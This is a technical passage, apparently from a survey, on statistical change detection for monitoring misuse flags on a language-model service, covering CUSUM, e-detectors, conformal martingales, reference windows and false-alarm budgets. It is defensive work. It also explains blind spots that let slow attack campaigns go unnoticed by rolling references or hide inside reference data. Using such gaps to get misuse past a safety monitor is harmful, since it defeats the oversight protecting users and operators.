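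An attacker who builds up gradually may never cause a visible difference from a rolling reference. Suppose a campaign raises the flag rate by two per 100,000 prompts each day. The midpoints of the live and reference windows are 1.75 days apart, so the live window exceeds the expected count by fewer than two flags, while chance variation is about seven. After 50 days the flag rate has doubled without an alert. With a frozen reference, the live window would have about 80 flags after 30 days, compared with an expected 50, a difference of more than four standard deviations.

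A frozen reference becomes outdated as new products, customers and habits make current traffic less like it. Eventually the chart shows a permanent alert that operators learn to ignore. A model update can make the reference obsolete in a day. If operators have kept the reference prompts, they can run them through the new model to get scores that reflect the old traffic and the new system.

Leong froze the reference in his experiments and calls this critical for the validity of his sequential tests. For long deployments, however, he recommends a rolling reference, because benign drift will break the assumption that future traffic resembles the calibration data. A dashboard can follow both recommendations by showing a rolling comparison for sudden changes and a frozen one for slow changes. A compromise is to use a lagged reference, for example by moving the three-day reference back four weeks.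 This would raise the difference in the gradual attack to about 30 flags per live window once the campaign had run for a month, and benign drift would accumulate for only a month.

Both types of reference can raise false alarms every day if traffic has a daily rhythm. *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the proceedings of a symposium on applied AI, gives the example of a payment company whose model uses the number of transactions in the last hour. Compared with training data from all hours, live data seem to drift during the day, even with windows of 1,000 points. The proceedings propose comparing data from 2 p.m. only with training data from the same time of day, which removes the false shift. Pinto and colleagues suggest building a rolling reference from matching periods on earlier days, but their five datasets had no strong daily pattern and they left the idea for later work.

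For a language model, matching by hour and weekday makes sense if students dominate in the evening and programmers during office hours. But it leaves little reference data. In the example service, one hour a week for eight weeks gives about 33,000 prompts and only 33 flags, so the reference flag rate has a relative standard error of 17%. Yearly seasons such as exam periods are even harder to match, since last year's scores probably came from a different model. Matching also doesn't prevent a rolling reference from absorbing a slow attack.

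### When the reference doesn't resemble the traffic

Developers often calibrate a monitor on a tidy public dataset. Leong tested what happens when benign traffic is more varied. He used only one detector, a fine-tuned DeBERTa text classifier with 86 million parameters. He combined benign prompts from five sources: the safety dataset WildGuardMix, general assistant conversations, code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations. The KS monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% on the original traffic to 23.4% on the mixture. It fell to 2.6% after he recalibrated the alarm threshold on representative traffic.

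Creative writing caused most of the problem. The classifier scored 62% of creative prompts above 0.5, and Leong removed every prompt with such a score before the test. The remaining creative prompts still had a detectably different distribution under KS. The filter removed the benign prompts that would have most disturbed a chart of flag rates, so unfiltered traffic might have produced even more false alarms. The filtered mixture was also less diverse than planned, since just over half of its 3,768 prompts came from WildGuardMix and only 2% were code.

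Results for CUSUM, a detector that adds up small deviations over time, conflicted. In one run, its false-alarm rate rose to 100% on the mixed traffic, but in another run of nominally the same experiment, it rose only from 6.1% to 6.6%. Leong did not reconcile the two and makes no claim about CUSUM's robustness. The KS result is clearer, but recalibration probably reduces sensitivity. If the threshold is high enough that a day with more creative writing doesn't trigger an alarm, an attack that moves the distribution by the same amount won't trigger one either.

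Activation probes have a similar problem with their operating thresholds. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) trained a linear probe on a middle layer of the language model Vicuna-7B and set its threshold to block 1% of a corpus of general instructions. At that threshold, the probe blocked 1.8% of a sample from the same corpus, 26% of 100 benign prompts from a jailbreak benchmark, and 15% of a separate set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

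The benchmark's benign prompts are deliberate counterparts to its harmful ones, so the 26% flag rate does not predict the rate on ordinary traffic. But if only 5% of traffic changed from general instructions to prompts like these, the flag rate would rise from 1.8% to about 3.0%. Probes may flag so many of these benign prompts partly because they respond to topic as well as harm. The middle-layer probe ranked prompts from one harmless corpus above prompts from another with an AUROC of 0.79, where a pure harm detector would get about 0.5. An early-layer probe separated the two harmless corpora better (0.87) than it separated harmful from benign prompts (0.64).

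The gap was in the same direction but smaller on agent data. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, the thresholds of activation-based monitors were intended to give false alarms on 10% of tasks, but they gave false alarms on 18.7% to 20.0% of test tasks. A deployed detector's own recent traffic is therefore the safest reference, even though it is unlabelled.

### Reference size and hidden attacks

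A larger reference reduces noise, but with diminishing returns. The variance of a comparison is roughly proportional to 1/n + 1/m for n live and m reference prompts. When m equals n, the noise (standard deviation) is 41% higher than with an unlimited reference. When m is six times n, as in the payment system, it is 8% higher.

Leong's experiments show how much reference size can matter when samples are small. He mixed rewritten harmful prompts into a stream of benign ones until they made up 30% of it, and monitored the text classifier's scores in a window of 100. The KS test detected the change in four of ten streams with 100 reference scores, and in all ten with 500 reference scores and a threshold recalculated to match.

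Because flags are rare, estimating their rate requires a far larger reference. To collect 100 flags in a segment with 2% of the traffic, at a flag rate of 0.1%, operators need five million prompts across all traffic, or 50 days of the example service. By then the oldest data may no longer represent current use. Errors in a frozen reference also persist. If the reference contains 85 flags by chance where the true average is 100, the flag rate will look about 18% too high on every later day, and operators may mistake the steady excess for a campaign.

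Real traffic used as a reference may already contain attacks. Suppose a campaign makes up a share c of the reference and a share π of live traffic, and nothing else changes. The difference between the two score distributions is then (π − c)(F₁ − F₀), where F₁ is the score distribution of the campaign's traffic and F₀ that of all other traffic. If the campaign's share stays the same, the distributions don't differ, however large the campaign is. For example, a reference drawn before Anthropic's self-assessment technique uncovered large-scale misuse could easily have included some of that misuse.

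Reviewing the flagged prompts in a reference catches some of the misuse campaigns hidden in it. Operators should then remove only confirmed misuse. If they remove every flagged prompt, the reference flag rate becomes zero and ordinary false positives look like an attack. They should also rebuild old references when investigators discover a campaign, and investigate any sudden fall in the flag rate, because a campaign hidden in the reference may have stopped or started evading the detector.

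### Prompts from the same session

The calculations so far treat prompts as independent, although prompts from one session tend to have similar scores. Survey statisticians measure the effect with the design effect,

design effect = 1 + (b − 1)ρ,

where b is the number of prompts per session and ρ is the correlation between two prompts from the same session. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information.

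Take 10,000 prompts from 200 sessions of 50 prompts each, with a flag rate of 1%, so that 100 flags are normal:

| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Standard deviation of flag count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 0.02 | 1.98 | 5,051 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 | 1,695 | 24 |
| 0.3 | 15.7 | 637 | 39 |
| 1 | 50 | 200 | 70 |

A day with 160 flags would be six standard deviations above normal if prompts were independent, but at a correlation of 0.3 it is 1.5 standard deviations above, which does not justify an alert.

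Unequal session sizes reduce the effective sample size further. When sizes differ, Σb²/Σb replaces b in the formula. If one script sends 5,000 of the 10,000 prompts and the other 199 sessions share the rest equally, this value is about 2,513, and at a correlation of 0.3 the effective sample size is 13. Operators can estimate the design effect from their own logs by dividing the variance of daily flag counts by the variance expected if prompts were independent. If quiet days average 100 flags with a standard deviation of 30, the variance is 900 instead of about 100, so the design effect is about nine, though this figure also includes real differences between days.

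The same problem affects calibration. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* counts independent tasks, not rows of data, towards the minimum for setting a threshold. One of its datasets had 23 independent benign tasks for calibration, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% budget at 95% confidence, so the procedure set no threshold.

Tests that shuffle the data should keep correlated values together in blocks. Song simulated sequences with no change, in which each value had a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one. A test at the 5% level that shuffled individual values raised a false alarm in 48.8% of sequences. Shuffling blocks of five values reduced this to 10.4%, and blocks of 20 reduced it to 4.5%. But the detection rate for real changes also fell, from 70.4% with blocks of five to 22.0% with blocks of 20. For a misuse detector, the natural block is a whole session, or a whole account if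 one user opens many sessions.

Leong suggests sampling at session boundaries instead, though he warns that this may not remove all the dependence. Keeping one prompt per session is simple, but it would leave only 200 prompts in the example, while the full data are equivalent to 1,695 independent prompts at a within-session correlation of 0.1. It would also keep only one prompt from an attacker who sends 50 harmful prompts in one session.

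## How do sequential tests detect a change as it happens?

The comparisons described so far test one live sample once. Monitoring requires repeating the test every hour, or after every prompt, and each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. If operators run a test at the 5% level on each hour's traffic and nothing ever changes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%, in the first day and 99.98% in the first week. A stricter level only delays the first false alarm, which at the 0.1% level comes after 1,000 hours on average, or about six weeks.

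Overlapping windows give similar results from one hour to the next, so false alarms build up more slowly, but they still build up. Song makes the same point about searches through past data: a threshold calibrated for one date chosen in advance may no longer control the error rate when analysts take the largest value over many dates. False alarms also add up within a single text, as they do over the steps of an agent's session. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, studied a detector that checks every token of a language model's answer for made-up claims. For answers of about 120 tokens, a false-alarm rate of 1% per answer requires a rate near 0.01% per token.

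Sequential tests update one statistic with every observation and signal a change when it crosses a threshold. The choice of threshold controls how often false alarms occur over time.

### Run length and delay

The average run length of a sequential monitor is the mean number of observations before the first alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of observations between a real change and the alarm. A higher alarm threshold increases both, so operators usually fix the shortest average run length they can tolerate and look for the monitor with the smallest delay.

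A monitor with a long average run length can still raise false alarms early. For example, one that raises an alarm on the first prompt half the time, and otherwise waits for 60 million prompts, has an average run length of 30 million. In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) therefore add a second guarantee to their own methods: with an average run length of at least γ, the chance of a false alarm in the first m observations is at most m/γ. For γ = 30 million and a million prompts a day, the chance of a false alarm on the first day is at most 3.3%.

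The detection delay depends on when the change occurs and on the data the monitor received before it. Lorden's 1971 criterion takes the worst case over both. According to *Quickest Change Detection* (2012), Pollak later proposed a less strict criterion that takes the worst case over change times but averages over the earlier data sequences that did not trigger an alarm.

### CUSUM

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, compares two explanations of each observation. Let p₀(x) be the probability of observation x before the change and p₁(x) its probability afterwards. The log-likelihood ratio

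ℓ = ln( p₁(x) / p₀(x) )

is positive if x is more typical of the changed traffic and negative if it is more typical of the old traffic. If the change came at prompt k, the evidence for it at prompt t is the sum ℓₖ + … + ℓₜ. Nobody knows k, so CUSUM uses whichever starting point gives the largest sum, or zero if every sum is negative.

This doesn't require recomputing all the sums. A new prompt adds the same ℓₜ to each of them, so the best starting point remains the best until its sum falls below zero, when it is better to start again. The whole search reduces to

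Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ℓₜ),  with S₀ = 0,

and the monitor raises an alarm when Sₜ reaches a threshold h. Before the change, ℓ is negative on average and S stays near zero. After the change, the average of ℓ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which measures how much information one observation carries about the change. S then climbs by about D per prompt and reaches h after roughly h/D prompts.

Page proposed the CUSUM test in 1954. He evaluated it by its average run length and by its delay when the change comes at the very beginning, according to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025). Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, showed that simple rules like CUSUM are asymptotically optimal. With h = ln γ, CUSUM's average run length is at least γ, and as γ grows, its worst-case delay approaches the smallest possible, about ln γ / D. Moustakides (1986), in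 *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, showed that CUSUM is also optimal for finite γ. If operators tune h so that the average run length is exactly γ, no other rule with that run length has a smaller worst-case delay.

These optimality results assume that observations are independent, that both distributions are known, and that the traffic changes once and stays changed. In misuse detection, prompts from one session resemble each other, nobody knows p₁ before the attack, and a campaign may stop after an hour. Lai extended the theory to dependent data in 1998, but his result also holds only in the limit of long run lengths, and computing the ratios requires a model of the dependence.

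### A doubled flag rate

Take a service with a million prompts a day, on which an attack raises the flag rate from 0.1% to 0.2%. The operators accept one false alarm a month, so the average run length must be at least 30 million prompts. Each observation is simply whether the detector flagged the prompt:

- A flagged prompt adds ln(0.002/0.001) = 0.693.
- An unflagged prompt adds ln(0.998/0.999) = −0.0010.

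After the change, the average step is D = 0.002 × 0.693 − 0.998 × 0.0010, or about 0.00039. The threshold is ln(30,000,000) = 17.2, and dividing it by the unrounded D gives a delay of about 45,000 prompts, which is just over an hour at 41,667 prompts an hour. In that time the detector flags about 89 prompts, compared with about 45 at the old rate.

An hourly flag count would also catch this attack, because 83 flags where 42 are normal is an excess of more than six standard deviations. CUSUM is more useful for smaller changes, because the data effectively determine the length of its window. If the rate rises by only half, an hourly count exceeds its normal mean by about three standard deviations, which is hard to act on when the test runs 720 times a month. A CUSUM designed for that rise accumulates evidence across hours and detects it in just under four hours at the same threshold.

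The delay for the doubled rate can be shorter still, because the threshold ln γ is much higher than necessary here. It gives the chart a true average run length of over 100 billion prompts, or about 300 years. Suppose the operators instead add up the same ratios but update the chart only once per thousand prompts. A month is then 30,000 batches, Lorden's threshold is ln(30,000) = 10.3, and each batch carries 0.387 units of information. The delay falls to 27 batches, or about 40 minutes, with the same guarantee of a month between false alarms. So 45,000 prompts is not a lower limit on the delay. Lorden's formula describes very long run lengths, and 30 million prompts is too short when each prompt carries so little information.

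A chart designed to detect a doubling of the flag rate detects larger rises sooner and can miss smaller ones. If the rate rises to 1%, the alarm comes after about 2,900 prompts, or four minutes. If it rises only to 0.14%, the average step is still negative, and the chart raises an alarm only by chance. Repeated prompts can also set off the alarm. If the detector flags one student's thirty rephrasings of a question within a few minutes, they add 20.8 to S, which is enough to trigger the alarm on their own, so it is again worth charting flagged accounts as well as flagged prompts.

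Recording only flags also discards information. Suppose the attack's prompts all score in a very high band that normally contains one prompt in 10,000. A chart of that band would reach the threshold of 17.2 in about 15 minutes, because the attack makes such scores eleven times as common. Itkin proves a more general result about lost information for CUSUM charts that use a bounded score in place of the true log-likelihood ratio. For long run lengths, the detection delay grows by a factor of D/I, where D is the information in the features and I is the information rate that the score achieves. In his hallucination detector, D/I was 4.5.

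### What EWMA and Shiryaev–Roberts remember

| Method | Update after each observation | What it remembers |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | S ← max(0, S + ℓ) | Evidence since the most likely starting point |
| EWMA | Z ← (1 − λ)Z + λx | Everything, with older observations counting less |
| Shiryaev–Roberts | R ← (1 + R) · e^ℓ | Evidence for every possible starting point, added up |

The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) needs no model of the attack. Each new observation multiplies the weight of every earlier one by 1 − λ, so λ sets the length of the memory. In a simulation with text-classifier scores, Leong used λ = 0.05, which puts half of the weight on the last 14 scores, far too few for rare flags. With λ = 1/50,000, half of the weight falls on the last 35,000 prompts. At a steady flag rate of 0.1%, the average then has a standard deviation of about 0.01 percentage points. If the flag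 rate doubles, the average gets halfway to its new level after 35,000 prompts, or about 50 minutes, which puts it five standard deviations above normal. A smaller λ would make smaller rises detectable but slow the response.

The Shiryaev–Roberts statistic R uses likelihood ratios, as CUSUM does, but adds up the evidence for all starting points instead of taking the best one. With no change, the likelihood ratio e^ℓ of each observation has mean 1, so the expected value of R grows by exactly one per observation. If the monitor raises an alarm when R reaches A, the average run length with no change equals the expected value of R at the alarm, which is at least A.

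In the flag example, a single flag can at most double 1 + R, so a threshold of 30 million gives an average run length between 30 million and about 60 million. This avoids the very large excess that the CUSUM threshold produces.

### Betting against the assumption of no change

Operators rarely know the score distribution exactly, but they can still rank scores. A conformal p-value compares the latest score with all the scores so far, including itself:

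pₜ = (number of higher scores + u × number of equal scores) / t,

where u is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. The third-highest of 1,000 scores gets a p-value between 0.002 and 0.003. If the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever the score distribution.

In a test martingale, a bettor starts with one unit of wealth and bets that the p-values are not uniform. Each p-value multiplies the bettor's wealth by some factor. For example, *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the factor 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1. With ε = −1, the bettor expects unusually high scores, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 1.49 and a p-value of 0.99 multiplies it by 0.51. If the p-values are uniform, the factor averages 1 and expected wealth stays at one unit.

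By Ville's inequality, a bettor who starts a fair game with a wealth of one has at most a 1/c chance of ever reaching a wealth of c. If the chance were higher, the bettor could stop on reaching c and have an expected wealth above one, which is impossible in a fair game. A monitor that raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. This is stricter than a guarantee on the average run length, because any monitor with a finite average run length will eventually raise a false alarm.

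The guarantee delays detection, because fair bets tend to lose money when the bettor keeps reinvesting. A gain of 49% followed by a loss of 49% leaves 76% of the stake. After 1,000 ordinary prompts, someone who always bets with ε = −1 typically has about 10⁻²⁰ of a unit left and must win back the loss before an alarm is possible. The growing comparison sample adds to the delay, because scores from the changed traffic join it and gradually come to look normal, as they do with a rolling reference.

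Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that these delays can be severe. In one example, the delay is at least about 9% of the quiet period before the change, even though the bettor chose the right bet for that change. After a year of normal traffic, the alarm would come at least about a month late. They also show that the established CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts versions of conformal martingales can have delays that grow with the square root of the average run length γ, although growth of ln γ is achievable.

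### E-detectors

The remedy is to let a new bettor start at every observation. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, build a general theory on this idea. An e-detector is a nonnegative statistic M that satisfies

E[M at time τ] ≤ E[τ]

when nothing has changed, for every rule τ that decides when to stop using only the data so far. If the alarm comes at time N, when M first reaches A, then A ≤ E[M at time N] ≤ E[N], so the average run length is at least A.

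Adding up the wealth of all the bettors gives a Shiryaev–Roberts e-detector. After t observations, t bettors have put in one unit each, and none of them can expect a profit. Using only the richest bettor's wealth gives the CUSUM version. The sum is never smaller than its largest term, so at the same threshold the Shiryaev–Roberts version never raises the alarm later than CUSUM. Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts version when operators can't work out a tighter threshold for CUSUM.

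The flag example fits this framework, with each flag doubling a bettor's wealth and each unflagged prompt multiplying it by 0.999. The bet is fair or unfavourable as long as every prompt's chance of being flagged, given everything before it, is at most 0.1%. The guarantee on run length holds even if the rate varies below that limit, and it requires no assumptions about the attack. But sessions can break the 0.1% condition. After the student who keeps rephrasing a question has one prompt flagged, the chance that the next is flagged is far higher.

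Shin and colleagues also cover averages of any bounded quantity, which would include the average misuse score. They tested this on the Cleveland Cavaliers' basketball results, looking for a rise in the average margin from at most −1 to above 1 and assuming only that the margin in any game stays within 80 points. Their e-detector, with an average run length of at least 1,000 games, identified the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned.

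An average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, so operators can average charts designed for different attacks. The average of three charts raises an alarm by the time any one of them reaches three times the threshold, so averaging requires at most ln 3 = 1.1 extra units of evidence. For the doubled flag rate, gathering that evidence takes about 2,800 prompts, or four minutes.

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas apply the same restarts to conformal p-values and choose the bets and scores from the data. If every bettor starts with one unit, the method controls the average run length, and its delay approaches ln γ / D, the same leading term as for a CUSUM given both distributions. If the starting stakes total at most one unit, the method instead limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, and the delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. Their proofs assume independent observations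 and a long period before the change, which provides enough data to estimate what normal scores look like. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) also treats the case where both distributions are unknown but come from the same model class.

### Tolerating mild shifts

A conformal martingale tests whether the order of the scores matters, so it cannot distinguish a change caused by exam season from one caused by an attack. Prinster and colleagues designed a system called WATCH to tolerate mild shifts. It runs two martingales side by side, one of which monitors only the model's inputs. When that one detects a change, WATCH trains a classifier to estimate how much more or less common each type of input has become. It then weights the old scores to match when it calculates new p-values. For example, if older patients have become twice as common in a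 hospital, past scores from older patients count twice.

If the reweighting accounts for the change, the main martingale's p-values remain uniform and it raises no alarm. An alarm means that the inputs have changed too much for the correction to work, or that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed. The martingale that monitors inputs helps distinguish these cases, because it may raise no alarm in the second. In a test with image classifiers, a mild change in brightness triggered an alarm from the standard martingale but not from the weighted one, which raised an alarm when the corruption became severe.

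WATCH is hard to transfer to misuse detection. Its scores measure prediction errors and therefore require the true outcome of each case, which misuse detectors usually lack. An attack campaign also changes the inputs, so a monitor that adapts to whatever has become more common could adapt to the campaign instead of flagging it.

### Leong's scan martingale

Leong built a simpler betting monitor for safety classifiers and tested it on text classifiers, not on activation probes. It works as follows:

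1. Collect 500 benign scores and freeze them as the reference.
2. Give each live score a two-sided p-value. This is twice the smaller of two shares, the share of scores at least as high and the share at least as low, with the live score itself included. The smallest possible value is 2/501, or about 0.004.
3. Multiply the bettor's wealth by 0.3 · p^(−0.7). P-values below 0.18 increase the wealth and larger ones reduce it.
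4. Start a new bettor at every score and keep only the latest 50.
5. Raise an alarm when any bettor's wealth exceeds 50/α. For α = 0.05, that is 1,000.

A score above every score in the reference multiplies the wealth by about 14, so three in a row are enough to raise an alarm. The design suits attacks that make up a large share of the traffic for a short time. If an attack makes up 0.1% of prompts, only about one in twenty 50-prompt windows contains any attack prompts. Because the p-values have a lower limit, the test also barely distinguishes a score at the top of the reference from a far more extreme one.

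Leong reports low false-alarm rates in tests but says he hasn't proved a long-run guarantee. One obstacle is that the monitor uses a single frozen reference, whose errors affect every p-value, while each p-value is valid only on average over all the references he might have drawn. Suppose that, by chance, 12% of ordinary traffic scores above the boundary of the reference's top tenth, an error of a size that is common with 500 reference scores. A bet that multiplies wealth by 1.9 in the top tenth and by 0.9 elsewhere would be fair at 10%, but at 12% it gains 2% on average with every prompt. After 500 prompts, expected wealth is about 20,000 units even though nothing has changed, so Ville's inequality doesn't apply.

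Early versions of the paper by Prinster and colleagues stated that their weighted p-values were independent. They later found a counterexample with three observations, in which each p-value was uniform but two of them depended on each other, and they added an assumption that restores the result. Leong drew his test streams from the same 500 scores that he used as the reference, so his tests could not reveal errors in the reference.

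The other obstacle is the number of bettors. Dividing α among 50 bettors covers a stream of at most 50 scores, which is about four seconds of traffic at a million prompts a day. After that, new bettors keep starting, and each has its own chance of a false alarm. Even if every bet were fair, the theorem by Shin and colleagues would guarantee an average run length of only 1,000 scores at this threshold, or about a minute and a half, though the actual run length may be much longer. To guarantee an average of 30 million scores, the operators would have to raise the wealth threshold to 30 million, and an alarm would then take seven extreme scores in a row instead of three.

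Leong suggests two other solutions, which are to give each new bettor a smaller share of one total error budget or to calibrate the threshold on simulated streams that are as long as the planned deployment. The error budget corrects only for the number of bettors, so it still requires fair bets. A larger reference would make the bets closer to fair. A growing reference, as in standard conformal martingales, would make them exactly fair for exchangeable scores, but scores from a slow attack would also become part of the reference.

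## How are alarm thresholds set without constant false alerts?

If operators test 200 charts every hour at the 5% level, they can expect 240 false alarms a day when nothing is wrong. Thresholds should therefore be based on how many false alarms staff have time to investigate. If they can handle one a month, each test can have only a 1 in 144,000 chance of a false alarm, because 200 charts produce 144,000 hourly tests in 30 days. A chart with independent tests would then run for about 16 years, on average, between false alarms.

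Large attacks remain easy to detect at this level because extreme values are rare under normal conditions. In the service with a million prompts a day and a flag rate of 0.1%, the detector normally flags about 42 prompts an hour. The alarm threshold for that chart is 54 flags at the 5% level and 74 under the monthly budget. With the threshold at 74, an attack that doubles the flag rate still has an 86% chance of triggering the alarm in any hour. For an attack that raises the rate by half, the chance falls from 87% at the lower threshold to 9% at the higher one.

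### Dividing the budget among charts

This calculation is a form of the Bonferroni correction, which divides an overall error rate by the number of tests. If each of m tests has level α/m, the chance of at least one false alarm is at most α, however the tests depend on one another. Correlation between tests doesn't change the average number of false alarms either, because that average is the sum of the tests' levels.

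Correlation between charts makes false alarms cluster. Charts for products, languages and prompt lengths all count the same prompts, so one unusual hour can set off several of them. If all 200 charts moved together, the budget above would give 200 simultaneous alarms once in 16 years. Staff would treat those as one incident, so they could use a level of 1 in 720, or 3.0 standard deviations instead of 4.35. Real charts are only partly correlated, but Bonferroni is still stricter than necessary if the budget counts incidents.

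Tests on overlapping windows are correlated too. Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026), in *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, simulated daily monitoring of the kind that researchers use on smartphone data from psychiatric patients. They aimed for a 20% chance of any false alarm in 14 days. With a single measurement per day, they found:

| Method | False alarm within 14 days | Detects a shift of one standard deviation |
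|---|---|---|
| 5% test every day | 31% | 64% |
| Bonferroni | 11% | 45% |
| Šidák | 12% | 47% |
| Threshold from simulated no-change data | 22% | 57% |

The Šidák correction is slightly less strict than Bonferroni and assumes independent tests. Each day's test used the smallest of seven p-values, one for each possible date of the change, but the Bonferroni threshold corrected only for the 14 days. The false-alarm rate was still about half the intended rate, which shows that the overlapping tests were strongly dependent.

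Halme and Koivunen explain in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) that the delay of a sequential test grows with the logarithm of its average run length. Dividing one false-alarm budget among 200 charts therefore requires ln 200 = 5.3 more units of evidence from each. A CUSUM chart designed to detect a doubled flag rate needs about 13,700 prompts to gather that extra evidence. The whole service receives that many in 20 minutes, but a language with 5% of the traffic takes more than six hours.

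### Controlling the share of false alarms

Operators may care less about the number of false alarms than about the share of alarms that are false. The expected share is called the false discovery rate, and the standard way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. Given m p-values and a target rate α, the procedure finds the largest k for which the kth smallest p-value is at most kα/m, then raises alarms for the k smallest. With 200 charts and a 10% target, a single affected chart needs a p-value of 0.0005 or less, but if ten charts respond to the same attack, 0.005 is enough for each.

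That procedure needs all the p-values at once, but a monitor must decide every hour, before the later ones are available. A streaming method called LORD adds up the significance levels it has used so far, divides the sum by the number of alarms (or by one if there are none), and keeps the result below the target. If no alarm occurs for a year, the levels of 1.75 million tests on 200 charts must sum to less than 0.1, so they average below 6 in 100 million, which is over 100 times stricter than the monthly budget.

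*Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (Rebjock, Kurt and colleagues, 2021) explains that researchers call this shrinkage "alpha-death". It is worst when real anomalies are rare, as they are in misuse monitoring. The paper's remedy is to give older tests less and less weight, so that the level never falls below a fixed minimum. If the memory lasts about a month, the target is 10% and the method's smoothing constant is one, the minimum is about 0.1/144,000, which corresponds to one false alarm every ten months. With this weighting, the guarantee covers only a discounted false discovery rate, in which recent alarms count most.

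Controlling the false discovery rate also conflicts with a finite average run length. A monitor with a finite average run length will eventually raise an alarm even if nothing changes, and at that moment every alarm is false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, conclude that the worst-case false discovery rate of any such monitor is one. Some methods avoid this by raising their thresholds over time, but Halme and Koivunen note that these methods can take very long to detect late changes.

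Dandapanthula and Ramdas instead divide the error rate by the expected monitoring time, which they call error over patience. For a 10% false discovery rate over an expected 720 hours, the limit is 0.1/720 per hour. If nothing changes, this also guarantees an average of at least 7,200 hours, or 300 days, before the first alarm on any chart. Their method runs one e-detector per chart. With 200 charts, an e-detector must reach 1.44 million to raise an alarm if only one chart responds, but 144,000 is enough for each if ten respond.

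Correlation is a bigger problem here than for Bonferroni. *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values* (2026) notes that LORD and related methods don't control the version of the false discovery rate it studies under arbitrary dependence. Methods that replace p-values with e-values, which measure evidence as a bettor's winnings, can do better. *e-GAI* (2025) reports that one of them, e-LOND, works under arbitrary dependence, and develops a related method that makes a somewhat stronger assumption in order to detect more real effects. Dandapanthula and Ramdas also allow dependent charts, provided that each e-detector stays valid for someone who can see all the others. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (2025) offers three procedures for changing sets of data streams, which could suit operators who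 add and remove charts as products change.

False discovery control is most useful when there are many real discoveries, as when a monitor tests thousands of accounts and finds some abuse every day. Campaign alarms are too rare to benefit much, and a monthly limit on false alarms is easier to explain and check.

### Thresholds from replayed traffic

Formulas for chance variation assume independent prompts and known distributions. Operators can avoid many of these assumptions if they replay traffic in which nothing changed and see how high the statistics go:

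1. Build many no-change streams, for example by drawing whole sessions at random from reference traffic.
2. Run every stream through the complete monitor, with the same windows, charts and testing schedule as in live use.
3. Record the largest value that the statistic reaches in each stream.
4. Set the alarm threshold at a high percentile of these maxima.

If 97% of the maxima fall below the threshold, a new stream of the same length has roughly a 3% chance of a false alarm. The method accounts for overlapping windows because the replayed windows overlap in the same way. To cover several charts, operators can convert each chart's statistic to a p-value and record the smallest p-value in each stream. Song points out that repeating the entire search this way accounts for the dependence that the Bonferroni correction leaves out.

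Leong used 50 streams and the 97th percentile for his KS monitor. He tested it on four text classifiers, none of them an activation probe, with 200 no-change control runs for each:

| Classifier | Runs with a false alarm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Text-Moderation | 2.0% | 0.8% to 5.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 3.0% | 1.4% to 6.4% |
| ShieldGemma | 8.0% | 5.0% to 12.6% |
| DeBERTa | 9.5% | 6.2% to 14.4% |

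A scan martingale tested on resampled reference scores gave false alarms in 0.0% to 1.0% of streams with no change. Its settings were the same for all four classifiers.

The KS tests also reused data, since every control run contained the same 500 prompts and one of the 50 calibration streams consisted of those prompts too. The 200 runs are far from independent, so the intervals probably understate the uncertainty. Leong acknowledges that the rates are not an independent held-out estimate. Martin and colleagues, by contrast, set their thresholds on 1,000 simulated datasets and tested them on 1,000 new ones. Their false-alarm rates were 8% to 11% for a 10% target and 20% to 23% for a 20% target.

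The rates in the table also apply to very short streams. The example service handles 500 prompts in about 43 seconds, or 2,000 such streams a day. The monitor would raise about 40 false alarms a day at a rate of 2.0% per stream, and about 190 at 9.5%.

### How noisy is a threshold from 50 streams?

The 97th percentile of 50 maxima lies close to the second-largest value. Two extreme streams therefore largely determine the threshold, and a different set of 50 could easily give a different one. If the maxima are independent and have a continuous distribution, the chance that a new stream exceeds the second-largest of 50 follows a Beta(2, 49) distribution. Its mean is 2/51, or 3.9%, but it varies widely from one calibration to the next. More streams reduce the variation:

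| Calibration streams | Threshold | Mean false-alarm rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2nd-largest maximum | 3.9% | 0.5% to 10.7% |
| 200 | 6th-largest | 3.0% | 1.1% to 5.7% |
| 1,000 | 30th-largest | 3.0% | 2.0% to 4.1% |

All four of Leong's KS rates lie within the first range. With four independent thresholds, at least one would have a true false-alarm rate of 9.5% or more about one time in six. The fivefold difference between the classifiers may therefore come largely from noise in the thresholds. Leong calls the threshold a noisy order statistic but didn't test whether this noise explains the difference. His thresholds may be even noisier than the table implies, because he took the calibration streams from a pool of 1,000 prompts at intervals of 50, so neighbouring streams shared most of their prompts.

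If operators applied his rule to day-long streams, the average false-alarm rate of 3.9% would mean about one false alarm a month. But the 95% range runs from one in about 200 days to one every nine days, and operators wouldn't know their own rate until they had run the monitor for months.

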